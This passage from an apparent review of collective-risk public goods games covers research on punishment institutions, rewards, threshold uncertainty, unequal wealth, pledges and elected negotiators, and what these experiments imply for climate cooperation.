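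Uncertainty about the deadline also made contributions less equal. Fewer players gave exactly half their endowment, and more gave well above or below half. In the successful groups, players tended to give more after a round in which the others had been generous, and less after one in which they hadn't. This pattern did not appear when the deadline was known. Giving early can thus prompt others to give, but early givers also risk being exploited by people who never do.

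### Who pays for punishment

Large enough fines would remove the incentive to free ride, but somebody has to fund the body that imposes them. Everyone gains from having that body, whether or not they helped pay for it, so punishment is itself a public good, which researchers call a second-order public good. People can free ride on it by contributing to the original target and leaving others to pay for enforcement.

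Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, added a third kind of player, the punisher, to the model. Punishers contribute 10% of their endowment towards the target, as ordinary contributors do, and pay a further 3% to a sanctioning body. If enough players pay into this body, it fines every free rider 30% of an endowment. The simulations had a population of 100 in groups of four, and each group needed three contributors.

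The study compared two ways of organising the punishment. In one, a single global body covered the whole population and needed the support of 25 of the 100 players. In the other, each group of four players could set up a local body with the support of one member.

| Risk of loss | Groups succeeding with one global body | Groups succeeding with local bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

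At 50% risk, most groups succeeded even without punishment, so it hardly mattered whether the sanctioning body was global or local. At 20% risk, a global body with enough support drove out the free riders with its fines, but this then eroded its support. Punishers kept paying 3% with nobody left to fine, while ordinary contributors saved that money and earned more. Players copied the ordinary contributors until support fell below 25, at which point the fines stopped and free riding returned. Local bodies didn't all collapse together, because even when punishers were scarce, some groups happened to include one, and free riders there still paid the fine.

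In this comparison, a single volunteer could set up a local body, and a payment of 3% was enough to fine up to three free riders 30% each. The global body required 25 volunteers at once, which was much harder to coordinate. As in the earlier model, each small group also faced its own disaster, so the simulations did not test whether local enforcement could protect a shared atmosphere.

Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014), in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, nevertheless concluded that global institutions such as the UN "do not increase the odds" of solving climate change. This model doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Other assumptions can favour central enforcement. In *Central governance based on monitoring and reporting solves the collective-risk social dilemma* (2018), a central authority that relies on monitoring and reports of free riding can produce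 a sudden rise in cooperation. The more useful lesson is that a sanctioning body needs funding that continues when it succeeds. Ostrom's villages often had such funding because their members paid for monitoring as part of using the resource.

### Rewards first, then fines

Rewards cost money too, but they act at a different stage. Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019) gave each group a fixed budget to reward its contributors equally or fine its free riders equally, in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*. In one set of simulations, each group had ten members and a budget equal to a quarter of one player's endowment, and contributing cost a tenth of a player's endowment.

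Under these rules, a lone contributor receives the whole budget, two and a half times their contribution. Two contributors also gain overall, even if their group misses the target. Rewards therefore lower the tipping point, and a large enough budget removes it. But when all ten contribute, each receives only 2.5% of an endowment, so rewards do little to persuade the last few free riders. Fines put more pressure on those last few, because a single free rider bears the whole fine. When nine out of ten free ride, the budget is spread so thinly that each barely notices the fine.

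The best policy was to reward contributors until they made up half the population, and then fine free riders instead. If the danger seemed small, switching too late did less harm than switching too early. Góis and colleagues found this result encouraging for international agreements, where punishment is difficult, because rewards matter most at the beginning.

Their budget comes from outside the game, however, and the best mix may be different when players have to fund the incentives themselves. *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (2021) models players who impose both rewards and fines, and finds that with local bodies it is always best to use rewards alone. In both models, rewards are good at getting cooperation started, but the results don't settle whether fines should follow.

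### When the danger responds to behaviour

Most of these models keep the risk and the cost of contributing fixed. In reality, cooperation can make a danger less likely and further cooperation cheaper, for instance by lowering the price of clean technology. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which free riding raises both the risk and the cost, and contributing lowers them.

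The worst outcome, in which nobody contributes and both risk and cost are at their maximum, is always stable in the basic version of this model. A lone contribution still achieves nothing, so a growing danger may not frighten people into action.

Better outcomes can be stable too. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, groups of eight need five contributors, and the population can settle with 70% contributing and a risk of about 22%. If more people contributed, the risk would fall and some would stop contributing. If somewhat fewer did, the risk would rise and contributing would become worthwhile again. Which outcome a population reaches depends on the initial risk and cost as well as on how many people contribute at first. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that a temporary subsidy could have a lasting effect if it moved the population far enough to reach a better outcome.

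A similar barrier can stop people from adopting an effective protective measure. In *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied protection, such as a disease surveillance network across several countries, that costs extra and works only if enough members of a group provide it. Once active, it also protects free riders. A member gains by providing it only if the chance that their contribution completes the required number, multiplied by the loss this would prevent, exceeds the extra cost.

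When almost nobody provides the protection, one more provider has almost no chance of completing the required number, so making the protection more effective barely helps it spread. Greater effectiveness can sustain the protection once it is common. A better technology would therefore still need other support to get started, such as an agreement among its first users or a subsidy for them.

Better information about risk also has mixed effects. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026), the risk in each game could be anything from 0 to 100%. Some players paid to find out the risk and contributed only if it was above the level they would tolerate. These players raised cooperation when the payment was small and they tolerated little risk. When they acted only on risks above 60% or 80%, groups did worse than if every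 player had either always or never contributed, because the information mostly led players not to contribute.

### What the models leave out

Numbers such as the 29% minimum risk depend on the chosen group size, target and cost, and are not estimates for any real danger. Most of the models treat players as identical and allow only two levels of contribution. Santos and Pacheco acknowledge that real countries are better informed than the players in their model and can choose how much to do. Their model also leaves out reciprocity, although the experiment on uncertain deadlines suggests that it matters.

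In the models, contributing spreads because many groups face disaster many times, and people can see that groups with enough contributors fare better. Governments share a single planet, so they can't make that comparison, and an irreversible disaster would leave no chance to copy those who fared better. They would have to act on forecasts instead, which could help them respond before a catastrophe. Because states would learn differently from the simulated players, the speed at which cooperation spreads in a simulation is weak evidence of how quickly states would change course.

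Gavrilets and colleagues found that people's own views about the right amount to give mattered more than winnings, so people may not mainly copy whoever earns most. If those views spread through a population differently from profitable behaviour, the tipping points could be different. A public commitment by a few respected players might then have more influence than their share of the population suggests.

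## What happens when nobody knows where the danger begins

In the games described so far, players knew exactly how much their group had to contribute, but governments trying to prevent dangerous climate change don't know how much is enough. For instance, evidence from the Earth's past suggests that the large polar ice sheets become unstable somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the atmosphere has already passed the lower figure.

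In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), the economist Scott Barrett argued that threshold uncertainty, or not knowing where the threshold for catastrophe lies, could be what stops countries from cooperating. If they knew where it was, and crossing it would be bad enough, the fear of crossing it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Threshold uncertainty would usually turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

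### How a known threshold changes the game

Barrett had already worked out the theory when he and Astrid Dannenberg tested it in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put players in groups of ten and gave each player ten poker chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Players could cash in their chips or contribute them. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

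The cheap chips stood for ordinary cuts in emissions, and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The five-cent payments represented the benefit of slowing gradual warming. Without the €15 loss, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, because contributing a cheap chip costs a player 10 cents and returns only 5 to that player, but brings the whole group 50.

If the players know that the threshold is 150, it is an equilibrium for each player to contribute ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, at a cost of €6. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95 but leaves the group at 149, and so loses €15. Holding back all 15 chips would save only €5.25. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because one player's 20 chips can't reach 150.

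Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the risk of the €15 loss by one percentage point, which reduces the expected loss by €0.15.

| | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk from one more chip | 100 percentage points, for the 150th chip | 1 percentage point, for each chip after the 100th |
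| Value to the giver, including the 5 cents | €15.05 | €0.20 |
| Value to all ten players | €150.50 | €2.00 |
| Cost of an expensive chip | €1.00 | €1.00 |

The group does best by contributing all 200 chips, which would leave each player €14 better off than if nobody contributed. But an expensive chip returns only €0.20 to its owner, so a selfish player keeps it. The cheap chips alone can only bring the group to 100, the point where the risk begins to fall, so a selfish player keeps those too, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

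Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be has no such effect. If the loss could be from €10 to €20, the 150th chip still saves the player who contributes it €15 on average, and at least €10. Barrett joked that the collective action problem would disappear if someone built a doomsday machine that was certain to set off a catastrophe at a particular concentration of greenhouse gases.

### When a known threshold is enough

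Countries that know the threshold may still fail to cooperate if the disaster is only moderately bad. In one of Barrett's examples, with 20 countries, prevention is worthwhile for the group if the disaster would cost each country at least 50 units. But unless the disaster would cost it at least about 421, a country gains by dropping out, because it saves almost the whole cost of its own cuts and still enjoys most of the slower warming that the others pay for. Between 50 and 421, the countries therefore face a prisoner's dilemma.

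If the loss is large enough, a treaty can be self-enforcing, which means no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett illustrated this with the original €120 game at 90% risk. Suppose all six players sign a treaty to give €20 each, and then one leaves. The other five can cut their total to €84, so that the outsider has to give €36 to reach the €120 target. The outsider ends up with €4 instead of €20, and so doesn't gain by leaving.

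This works only if the other five stick to €84, and even then the outsider could let the group fail and expect to do no worse. Still, Barrett thought that a treaty should make a known disaster fairly easy to avoid, and that half the original groups failed mainly because the players couldn't communicate.

### Four versions of the experiment

Barrett and Dannenberg ran their game with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, with ten groups playing each of four versions. The instructions didn't mention the climate. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for money. Players first proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. After seeing everyone's proposals and pledges, they chose their contributions at the same time. In the versions with uncertainty, a volunteer then spun a computerised wheel to determine the loss,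 the threshold or both.

| What players knew | Average total proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss of €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold of 100 to 200, loss of €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

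As the theory predicts, uncertainty about the loss made little difference, while uncertainty about the threshold roughly halved contributions. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 contributed too little to reduce the risk at all. The other four reduced it to between 80% and 93%, but all four lost the draw. When the threshold and loss were both known, only two groups failed, and in each of them one player gave far less than promised.

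Threshold uncertainty also made pledges less reliable. When players knew the threshold, 98% of them gave at least as much as they had pledged. When they didn't, 82% gave less than their pledge if the loss was fixed, and 75% did if the loss was also uncertain. A promise to give 15 chips is believable when breaking it would cost the player €15, but much less so when breaking it would save money. Only about a third of players who didn't know the threshold proposed the 200 chips that would have made the group safe. Many others thought a lower figure would seem more realistic and so encourage people to contribute.

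The theory predicts that selfish players would give nothing. About a third of these players gave nothing, but slightly more gave exactly ten chips, the number they could give cheaply, so the players weren't entirely selfish.

One weakness of the comparison is that uncertainty also made complete safety more expensive. Reaching 150 chips cost each player €6, but reaching 200 cost €11. The higher price might have put off some players even if they weren't tempted to free ride.

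### How much uncertainty is too much

A second experiment largely deals with this objection. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, kept the average threshold at 150 but narrowed the range around it. If the range is *R* chips wide, one more chip reduces the risk by 1/*R*. An expensive chip is then worth its €1 cost to a selfish giver only if

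15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1, which means that *R* can be at most about 15.8.

Cooperation should therefore be possible when players know only that the threshold lies between 145 and 155, but not when the range is 140 to 160. The table includes the two fixed-loss versions from the first experiment.

| Threshold | Value of an expensive chip to its giver | Average total contributed | Players who gave at least their pledge | Outcome for the ten groups |
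|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 151 | 98% | 8 avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 154 | 80% | 4 removed the risk, 6 reduced it to between 20% and 70% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117 | 55% | None reduced the risk |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 113 | 46% | None reduced the risk |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77 | 18% | 1 reduced the risk to 93% |

Contributions fell most where the theory predicted. Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 reduced contributions by almost a quarter, but it raised the cost of complete safety by only about €0.50 per player, so cost alone is unlikely to explain the drop. When the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160 chips, even the group that contributed most gave 139, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

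The dividing line of 15.8 depends on the stakes. With a loss of €95 instead of €15, an expensive chip would be worth giving even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. A severe enough disaster can make contributing worthwhile even when the threshold is very uncertain. But the incentive to contribute depends on the decision-maker's own loss, and a small country suffers only a small part of the world's losses from climate change.

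Barrett pointed out that it is also an unusually favourable case when the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range, because each unit of effort then reduces the risk by the same amount until it reaches zero. If the threshold is more likely to lie near the middle of the range, the last few units of effort hardly change the risk, so countries have even less reason to eliminate it.

### Repeated play and unknown odds

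Players in these experiments knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but scientists often can't give odds for a real threshold. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) therefore tested an ambiguous threshold, one whose odds nobody knows.

The experiment used the original ten-round game, except that players were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold. Before rounds 1 and 6, players could exchange proposals for their group's total contribution. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew only that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240.

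For the ambiguous version, the researchers sent one student to another room to distribute 52 balls among the 13 amounts however they liked, without telling the student why. At the end, someone drew one of these balls to set the threshold. Neither the players nor the researchers knew the odds during the game.

| What players knew | Average total | Lowest and highest totals | Groups giving at least €120 |
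|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of €120 | €121 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 |
| 13 equally likely thresholds | €101 | €58 and €122 | 2 of 10 |
| Threshold with unknown odds | €83 | €26 and €118 | 0 of 10 |

Both kinds of uncertainty reduced contributions. Ambiguity seems to have reduced them more than known odds did, but with only ten groups in each version, the difference between €101 and €83 could be due to chance.

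The groups with known odds cooperated fairly well. The more players contribute, the less money they have left to protect, so guaranteeing success isn't worth the money. With 13 equally likely thresholds, a group earns the most on average by contributing €100, which gives it a 46% chance of success. These groups contributed almost exactly that, although selfish players would contribute at most €40 in total. Their lower contributions were therefore mostly a sensible response to the odds, and only the wide differences between groups suggest trouble cooperating.

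In both versions with an uncertain threshold, groups that gave more in the first round also gave more later, with correlations of 0.72 when the odds were known and 0.78 when they were unknown. With unknown odds, the groups' initial proposals predicted giving much less well than their first-round contributions did. One group that started with €6 gave only €26 in total, while another that started with €14 gave €118. Dannenberg and colleagues concluded that early payments reassure others in a way that talk can't. The correlation doesn't prove this, because groups with more generous members would also give more both early and late. But 40% of the players facing unknown odds said they had cut their contributions because others gave little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold.

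A larger experiment found that uncertainty about the threshold does not always reduce contributions. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a similar ten-round game in groups of five, with 25 groups in each version. Groups that knew only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens gave about as much as groups that knew it was 100. Uncertainty did lower contributions when the average threshold was 150, which required players to give three-quarters of what they had.

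The same contributions can protect a group less when the threshold is uncertain. A group that gives 100 tokens is safe if the threshold is 100, but has only an even chance if it could be anywhere from 50 to 150. Even so, the collapse in the single-decision games looks like an extreme case. Players in the repeated games could respond to what others gave, which may have helped. The games also differed in group size and in how much players stood to lose, so it isn't yet clear how much of the difference comes from repetition.

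### Whether real thresholds are sharp

Barrett's model treats perhaps a century of decisions as a single decision, followed by an immediate disaster. Real changes can be much slower. He cites an estimate that losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by two to seven metres over 300 to more than 1,000 years. Such a slow rise would only weakly deter a government that cares little about the distant future, even if it knew exactly where the threshold was.

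There is also more than one threshold, since different parts of the climate system may tip at different temperatures. Governments control only their emissions, whose effect on temperature is uncertain. Together, several uncertain thresholds produce a risk that rises fairly steadily with emissions, which brings back the incentive to free ride. But a world that has crossed one threshold can still gain by avoiding the next, whereas a group that misses its target in the game has wasted its money.

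Countries agreed in 2009 to treat 2°C of warming as the limit, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 added an aim of 1.5°C. Scientists do not know that the climate will tip at either temperature. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) criticises the idea of tipping points partly for blurring the distinction between policy targets and properties of the climate. It also argues that tipping points are too uncertain and abstract to spur action.

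The results in Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, don't contradict that last claim, though they may seem to. The paper compared their earlier results with a version of the poker-chip game that had no threshold and no €15 loss. Groups contributed 49 chips on average without a threshold, 77 with an uncertain one and 151 with a known one. An uncertain disaster therefore made people do more, though not enough to prevent it. But the players without a threshold also had less to lose, so the experiment shows that people respond to an added danger. It doesn't test whether describing the same danger as a tipping point would make them do more.

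### Whether early warning could help

Better science might reduce the uncertainty, but possibly too little or too late to help. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and researchers hope to use this pattern, called critical slowing down, as a warning. Barrett notes that this method can miss real thresholds and detect ones that don't exist. It also works only when a threshold is already close, and by then stopping may be very expensive or impossible. In the poker-chip game, narrowing the range from 100 chips wide to 20 would still have left it too wide for selfish players to cooperate.

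Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested what happens when a warning arrives partway through the ten-round game. Their 240 participants in Australia played in groups of six, and each person had $40. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew at first only that it was between $0 and $240. Before round 6, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

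The wider range had little effect. The narrower one raised total contributions to about the level of groups that had known the threshold from the start. It also more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss, but with ten groups in each version, the improvement was not statistically reliable. People can therefore raise their contributions after a poor start, if the warning is precise and they still have enough time and money.

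Those groups had received fairly good news, because the average threshold stayed the same. In their larger experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues tested a warning that the danger was closer than people had thought. Groups began with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, some groups learned that it was really between 135 and 165, and others that it was between 145 and 155.

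Both warnings led groups to give much more than groups that received none. This made them more likely to reach 100 tokens, the average threshold they had first expected, but often wasn't enough to reach the new threshold. Although the warned groups now had much more precise information, they did not give significantly more in total than groups that had faced a threshold of 100 to 200 from the beginning. A group of five could add at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so any group that had collected fewer than 50 when the warning came could no longer reach 150.

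## Unequal players, communication and elected representatives

In most of the experiments so far, players started with equal sums, decided only for themselves and had little chance to talk. But countries differ greatly in wealth, they negotiate for years, and their negotiators answer to governments and voters. Researchers have added each of these features to the collective-risk game.

### Rich and poor players

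In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) wanted to create an inequality like the one in the climate talks, where players inherit their wealth from earlier decisions. 240 students in Magdeburg played the ten-round game in groups of six, with €40 each, a target of €120 and a 50% risk of loss. A computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In half of the groups it took €2 a round from each player, and in the other half it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. Each group's account therefore held €36 when the players took over, but in the unequal groups three "poor" players had €28 left and three "rich" players still had €40.

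Half the groups of each kind could also make pledges. After round 3, each player announced how much they would give over the remaining seven rounds, and everyone saw the projected total. They pledged again after round 7 for the last three rounds. All players knew that the pledges were not binding.

| Groups that reached €120 | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
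| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Tavoni and colleagues concluded that inequality makes success harder and that communication makes it much more likely. The results point that way, but there were only ten groups of each kind. Without pledges, five of the equal groups succeeded and two of the unequal ones. If inequality had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in three. Pledging groups succeeded 13 times out of 20, and the others 7 times out of 20. If pledging had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine.

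After three rounds, each unequal group still needed €84, or €14 per player. If everyone gave €14, a rich player would finish with €26 and a poor player with €14. A poor player could expect the same €14 on average by giving nothing more and taking the risk, so splitting the remainder equally offered the poor no financial gain. If the rich gave €20 each and the poor €8 each, everyone would finish with €20.

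Successful groups came close to this second arrangement. Counting the €12 that the computer had taken from each poor player, rich and poor both contributed about €20 over the whole game. In groups that failed, the rich contributed about €13 and the poor about €18. The difference appeared in round 4, the first round the players controlled, when rich players gave an average of €3.17 in successful groups and €2.06 in failing ones. Generous early payments may have persuaded the poor to keep contributing. But groups with generous rich members would have collected more money anyway, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

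After the game, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have given more in the rounds they controlled.

### Who carries the burden

The poor players in Magdeburg didn't make up for rich players who held back, but poor players in two later experiments did. One of these was held at the games fair in Barcelona, where every group reached the target. In 26 of those groups, the six players started with sums ranging from €20 to €60, and the risk of loss was 90%. Vicens and colleagues found that players with €60 gave about €28 and players with €20 gave about €14. The richest gave twice as much money as the poorest but a smaller share of what they had, 47% against 71%. They started with three times as much as the poorest and finished with more than five times as much.

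Two-thirds of the Barcelona participants said contributions should be proportional to starting money. Among participants who started with €60, those who firmly supported this principle gave about €26, and the others about €30.

In the other experiment, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023, *When Fairness Is Not Enough*) put 240 adults recruited online into groups of four, with two players starting at £20 and two at £10. Each group needed to contribute £30 to avoid a 50% risk of loss. Before playing, participants said how much they thought each rich player and each poor player should fairly contribute in total. Their average answers were £7.50 for the rich and £4.04 for the poor, which would raise only about £23 per group.

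Even so, 48 of the 60 groups reached £30, because people, especially the poor, gave more than they had called fair. In successful groups, poor players gave 68% of their money and rich players 49%, compared with 40% and 41% in failing groups. The poor in successful groups kept about £3.20 each, less than the £5 they would have kept on average if nobody had given anything. It made little difference whether players had earned their starting money in an arithmetic task, won it in a lottery or didn't know which.

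Malthouse and colleagues had no groups with equal wealth, so they couldn't test whether inequality itself makes failure more likely. In the largest such test, *Challenging Conventional Wisdom* (2019), Waichman, Requate and colleagues ran 85 groups of students in Kiel and Rostock. A group that missed the target had a two-thirds chance of losing much of its remaining money.

| How the players differed | Groups that succeeded |
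|---|---|
| No differences: €40 each, and 75% of savings at risk | 8 of 21 |
| Three had €48 and three had €32 | 12 of 21 |
| Three would lose 90% of their savings and three would lose 60% | 14 of 21 |
| The poorer three would lose 90% and the richer three 60% | 13 of 22 |

The last version most resembles the climate problem, since poor countries are often more exposed to damage. If its players had cared only about their average winnings, no division of the cost would have suited them all, but more than half of the groups succeeded. Groups of equal players did worst, though most of the differences could be due to chance.

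Other results are just as mixed. Waichman and colleagues cite an experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues in which unequal wealth lowered the success rate from 87% to 62%, and another by Brown and Kroll in which the rate was 60% with equal wealth and 70% with unequal wealth. Overall, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that inequality prevents cooperation.

In all four experiments, rich players gave more money than poor ones once they could choose. Among successful groups, the results differed on how the burden compared with players' means.

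| Experiment | Money per player when free choice began | Share given by poorer players | Share given by richer players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues | €28 or €40 | about 29% | about 50% |
| Waichman and colleagues (unequal wealth only) | €32 or €48 | about 49% | about 51% |
| Malthouse and colleagues | £10 or £20 | 68% | 49% |
| Vicens and colleagues | €20 to €60 | 71% (those with €20) | 47% (those with €60) |

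Two features of the games could explain this. In Magdeburg, everyone had watched the poor pay €12 while the rich paid nothing, so it was natural to see the rich as behind on their contributions. In Barcelona, the risk of loss was 90%, so a player with €20 could expect to keep only €2 if nobody gave anything. That made it worth paying €14 to reach the target.

The choices players were offered may have mattered too. In Kiel and Rostock, players could give up to a tenth of their own starting money each round, which made it easy to think in percentages. Malthouse and colleagues gave everyone the same options of £0, £0.75 or £1.50. A player who always chose £0.75 would give 37.5% of their starting money if rich and 75% if poor. If this is part of the explanation, who pays could depend on whether negotiators talk about equal amounts or equal percentages.

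### How talk can help when it binds nobody

A promise can matter even to a selfish player in this game, because contributing pays if enough others are likely to do so. For example, one of the equal players in Magdeburg has €34 left after round 3. Suppose the player gives either €14 more or nothing, and the others either do their part or fall far short. Giving the €14 leaves €20 if the group succeeds and an average of €10 if it fails. Giving nothing leaves an average of €17. Giving is therefore better if the others are more than 70% likely to do their part.

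A pledge can be useful without being certain, as long as it raises the listener's confidence above that level. If everyone's confidence rises, keeping the pledge is also in each player's interest, which makes it more believable. Pledges can also settle how much each player will contribute, and let a group see that its plans are inadequate while it can still change them.

The Magdeburg players mostly kept their pledges. For the last three rounds, groups of equal players pledged €29.60 on average and gave €30, while unequal groups pledged €32.60 and gave €31.80. But these players knew the target, and pledges were much less reliable when Barrett and Dannenberg hid the exact target.

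Communication can help even if nobody promises anything. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) ran the game with 351 students in Kunming, China, at a 50% risk of loss. Between rounds, players in about half of the groups answered up to five yes/no questions, such as whether they expected to reach the target, were satisfied with the group's performance and wanted the group to invest more. They then saw only the majority's answers.

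| Group size | Success without questions | Success with questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 players | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 players | over 30% | about 60% |
| 11 players | about 10% | about 20% |

Each version had only eight groups of eleven, so the difference in the last row amounts to about one group. The researchers got nearly the same success rates when they repeated the experiment with 126 people in northern China and with 112 people from 33 countries.

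Most groups fell behind in the early rounds. Silent groups that eventually failed kept falling further behind, as if their members had given up. Groups that shared their answers recovered, and those that still failed usually missed the target narrowly. Wang, Jusup and colleagues found that free riders gave little throughout, while more cooperative players gave more as the deadline approached. Sharing answers seems to have kept willing players from losing hope and to have had little effect on unwilling ones. But the silent groups never saw the questions, so some of the improvement may have come simply from thinking about the target after every round.

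What negotiators talk about may also matter. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* describes a laboratory experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) in which groups did better when they negotiated a minimum contribution for everyone than when each party made its own commitment. This held even when nobody could enforce the agreement.

### Electing someone to negotiate

In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues divided groups of 18 students into six "countries" of three. In each country, one member played with the combined €120 of all three while the other two watched. The six representatives had to collect €360 between them, or everyone faced a 90% risk of losing what was left. The members of each country split equally whatever money it kept.

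Each group played three games of ten rounds. A computer picked the first representatives at random, and each country then voted before the second and third games. In most groups, all three members of each country first wrote a short statement of how they would play if elected. For comparison, other groups of six or 18 students played without representatives, with €40 each and a target of €20 per player.

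| Groups that reached the target, out of 15 | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six individuals | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Eighteen individuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Voters tended to elect representatives who would contribute less. The representatives they re-elected after the first game had contributed less than the ones they replaced. In the second election, candidates who promised to contribute less than a fair share won more often than expected from their share of the candidates. But voters whose own statements were fair chose a fair candidate 79% of the time, while those whose statements were selfish chose a selfish one 71% of the time. The winners generally played as they had promised.

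A country can gain from having a tough representative. Suppose one of the six always gives half as much as the others give on average. To reach €360, the other five must give about €65 each and keep €55. The tough representative gives €33 and keeps €87. The five are still better off giving, because each country could expect to keep only €12 if nobody gave anything. But the strategy works only if other countries don't copy it. If three representatives gave nothing, the other three could reach the target only by giving all their money.

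Milinski and colleagues found much the same pattern. In all three kinds of group, players who gave at least a fair share raised their contributions from one game to the next, while those who gave less did not raise theirs significantly. Groups therefore became more successful mainly because the fairer players paid more. Winnings rose for all players, but most for the selfish ones.

It is less clear how much harm the elections did. Representatives already gave less than individuals in the first game, before anyone had voted, so acting on behalf of others must have accounted for some of the difference. Their success rate rose after voting began, but practice may have hidden a harmful effect of the elections, since the groups of six individuals also improved. A version with randomly chosen representatives in all three games would have helped settle this.

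Pressure from constituents seems to matter even when delegates cannot be voted out. In *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game* (İriş, Lee and Tavoni, 2019), students in South Korea elected delegates who served for the whole experiment. Four delegates together had to collect 240 units, or sometimes an uncertain amount averaging 240. When they decided in a separate room, they gave about 17 units less in total than four people playing for themselves, but this difference could be due to chance.

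In another version, each delegate's two teammates sat behind them and each sent a note recommending how much to contribute. Total contributions were about 51 units lower than when people played for themselves. Delegates were free to ignore the notes, but tended to follow whichever recommended the smaller contribution. The design could not separate the effect of the notes from any effect of the teammates' presence.

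Voters don't always prefer selfish leaders. İriş and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamman, Weber and Woon (2011) in which groups of nine people elected one member to set everybody's contribution to a public good. Most groups chose somebody who made all nine contribute the maximum. Those voters had no outsiders to leave the cost to, whereas national voters can leave it to other countries. This may be why a candidate who promises to be tough in negotiations can appeal even to voters who want the negotiations to succeed.

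### What the games can say about countries

We can learn little about countries from the success rates, because they vary too much from one laboratory to another. At 50% risk, one of the original ten groups reached the target, while in Magdeburg five of the ten equal groups without pledges did. The computer's fair payments in the first three rounds may have encouraged the Magdeburg players to keep paying fairly. At 90% risk, success has ranged from a third of the groups to all of them. It is safer to rely on effects that appear in several experiments, such as people giving more when the risk is higher.

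Probably the least serious objection is that many players are students. The Barcelona players ranged from schoolchildren to pensioners, and Malthouse and colleagues recruited adults online. Both groups cooperated at least as well as students usually do, though this doesn't show that people behave the same way outside a game.

Small stakes are a bigger problem, and none of the experiments in this section tested their effect. The Magdeburg players earned about €17 on average for an hour's work. Multiplying every sum in the game by a million would not change the best choice for a player who cared only about average winnings, because that choice depends on proportions. But someone who gives up €5 to do the right thing may not give up €5 million, and many groups succeeded only because some players gave more than their fair share. The games could therefore make cooperation look easier than it is.

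Experiments have more directly addressed the objection that real thresholds aren't fixed and known. Uncertainty about the threshold often lowered contributions, and İriş and colleagues found the same with delegates. The voluntary pledges that countries make under the Paris Agreement will therefore probably do no better than the pledges in Magdeburg.

The experiments with representatives partly answer the objection that individuals are standing in for states. People gave less when they were acting for others who were watching, which suggests that ordinary versions of the game are, if anything, too optimistic. But a "country" of three students who share their winnings equally has no coal miners who would lose their jobs, no ministries with competing aims, and no later generation to bear the damage. Students also differ from diplomats, even after careful preparation. *COP21 climate negotiators'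 responses to climate model forecasts* compared people involved in the 2015 Paris talks with business students who had spent months preparing to play national delegates, and noted that national agendas influenced the students less than they influenced real negotiators.

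## When AI systems play the game or advise the players

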